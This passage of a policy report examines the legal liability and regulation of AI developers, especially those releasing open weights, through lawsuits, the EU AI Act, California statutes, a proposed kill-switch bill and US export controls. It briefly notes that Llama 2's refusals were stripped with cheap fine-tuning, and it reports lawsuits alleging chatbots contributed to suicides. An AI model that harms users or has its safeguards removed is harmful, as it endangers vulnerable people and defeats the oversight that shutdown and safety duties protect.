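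This calculation can change if competitors' similar models are already public. The same precautions may then reduce the chance of an attack by only a tenth of a percentage point, which prevents $1 million in expected harm and does not justify spending $2 million. The inevitability argument has legal force here because it concerns how much good the precautions would do. But judges assess care by what a reasonable developer would have known at the time, so a company that skipped its tests will struggle to use the argument. Hand's formula is also only a guide, and juries do not have to apply it.

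### Lawsuits so far

The main AI injury cases of 2025 and 2026 concern services that companies ran themselves. For example, families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides, and Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies* describes a suit against xAI over deepfake images. In these cases, the company may have records of what its model produced and could have intervened.

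*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is more relevant to developers further up the supply chain. The mother of a boy who killed himself after using a chatbot brought the case in Florida. The judge treated the chatbot as a product and allowed claims to proceed against both its maker and Google, but did not find Google liable. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* explains that the claims against Google relied on the specialised computing infrastructure it had provided, which went beyond generic business services. A developer that only publishes weights, by contrast, may have no dealings with the business that uses them.

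In 2025, England's High Court ruled on an intellectual property dispute over Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, it held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training, and found only limited trademark infringement. The court did not have to consider whether releasing the model was careless, or who is legally responsible for crimes committed with it.

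### What statutes require of open developers

Legislators have started to impose duties that do not depend on somebody getting hurt and suing. The main laws treat open release quite differently:

| Law | Status | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Removes some paperwork duties, but not for models with systemic risk |
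| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No exemption |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | No exemption |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Introduced in July 2026, and still a bill in August | Developers could not shut down copies that other people run |

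The EU AI Act exempts the developer of an open model from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The developer still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model freely, so a licence that forbids commercial use would not qualify.

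The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not the weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* explains that, for open models, the EU's voluntary code of practice puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on telling downstream users about risks.

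That threshold becomes less reliable as capable models take less compute to train. GPT-4 would be above it, but DeepSeek-V3, which is newer and scores higher, would be below it at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if the Commission notices the danger first.

Someone who modifies a model can also become its legal provider. The Commission's guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original, and limit the new provider's duties to the modification. For DeepSeek-V3, the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 2's refusals were once removed with $200 of computing. At $2 an hour, that would buy perhaps 100 hours on a modern chip, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. The threshold is thousands of times higher. The modification most likely to make a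 model dangerous can therefore be far too small to trigger these duties.

The new Product Liability Directive confirms that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If a defect and a third party's act both contributed to the injury, the third party's role does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim.

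The directive excludes free software only if it was supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a model is not covered, but a company that builds that model into a paid product is liable for defects in the product. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to a company that publishes free weights to attract customers to its paid service, and no court has yet interpreted the new exclusion. Models placed on the market before the directive applies remain under the older rules.

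California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. They must publish information about each new model before releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but victims cannot sue under these rules. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so releasing a model openly brings the same duties as offering it as a closed service.

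SB 53 also limits comparisons with other companies' models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if people can already get it in substantially similar form from another source, such as a library book. That source can't be a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model these companies build, so a developer can't rely on the same information being available from a competitor's chatbot.

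AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else, such as a criminal who used the developer's model, was at fault.

The AI Kill Switch Act would go further than any of these. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that defying an emergency shutdown order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, but that the bill would apply only to companies earning at least $500 million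 a year from a covered model. In early August, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) was still pressing Congress to pass the bill that year, citing hacks by closed models. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

No developer could do this for downloaded copies, so a strict version of the duty would effectively ban open release of the models it covered. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models, but says that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights.

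### What export controls can reach

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. A Lawfare article describes the order as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download.

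The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That supports the view that a government may gain little by restricting one company.

The order could work only because Anthropic still controlled the models, and even then its legal basis was uncertain. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether letting someone use a model through a service counts as handing over the technology, since the user never receives the weights.

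American export regulations generally don't cover published weights, because they exclude information that is freely available to the public. A January 2025 rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models explicitly excluded published ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes officials' reasoning that the benefits of allowing publication without a licence outweighed the risks at the time. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

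Even if the department changed its regulations, it could not retrieve copies already in circulation. It could still restrict chips, which Mishcon de Reya considers the only realistic target because they are scarce and physically traceable, while anyone can copy software at almost no cost. It could also try to stop an American company from publishing its next model, but that would raise a constitutional question. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption programs, though programmers write source code line by line and nobody writes a model's weights that way. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, and that any licensing system should therefore include First Amendment protections.
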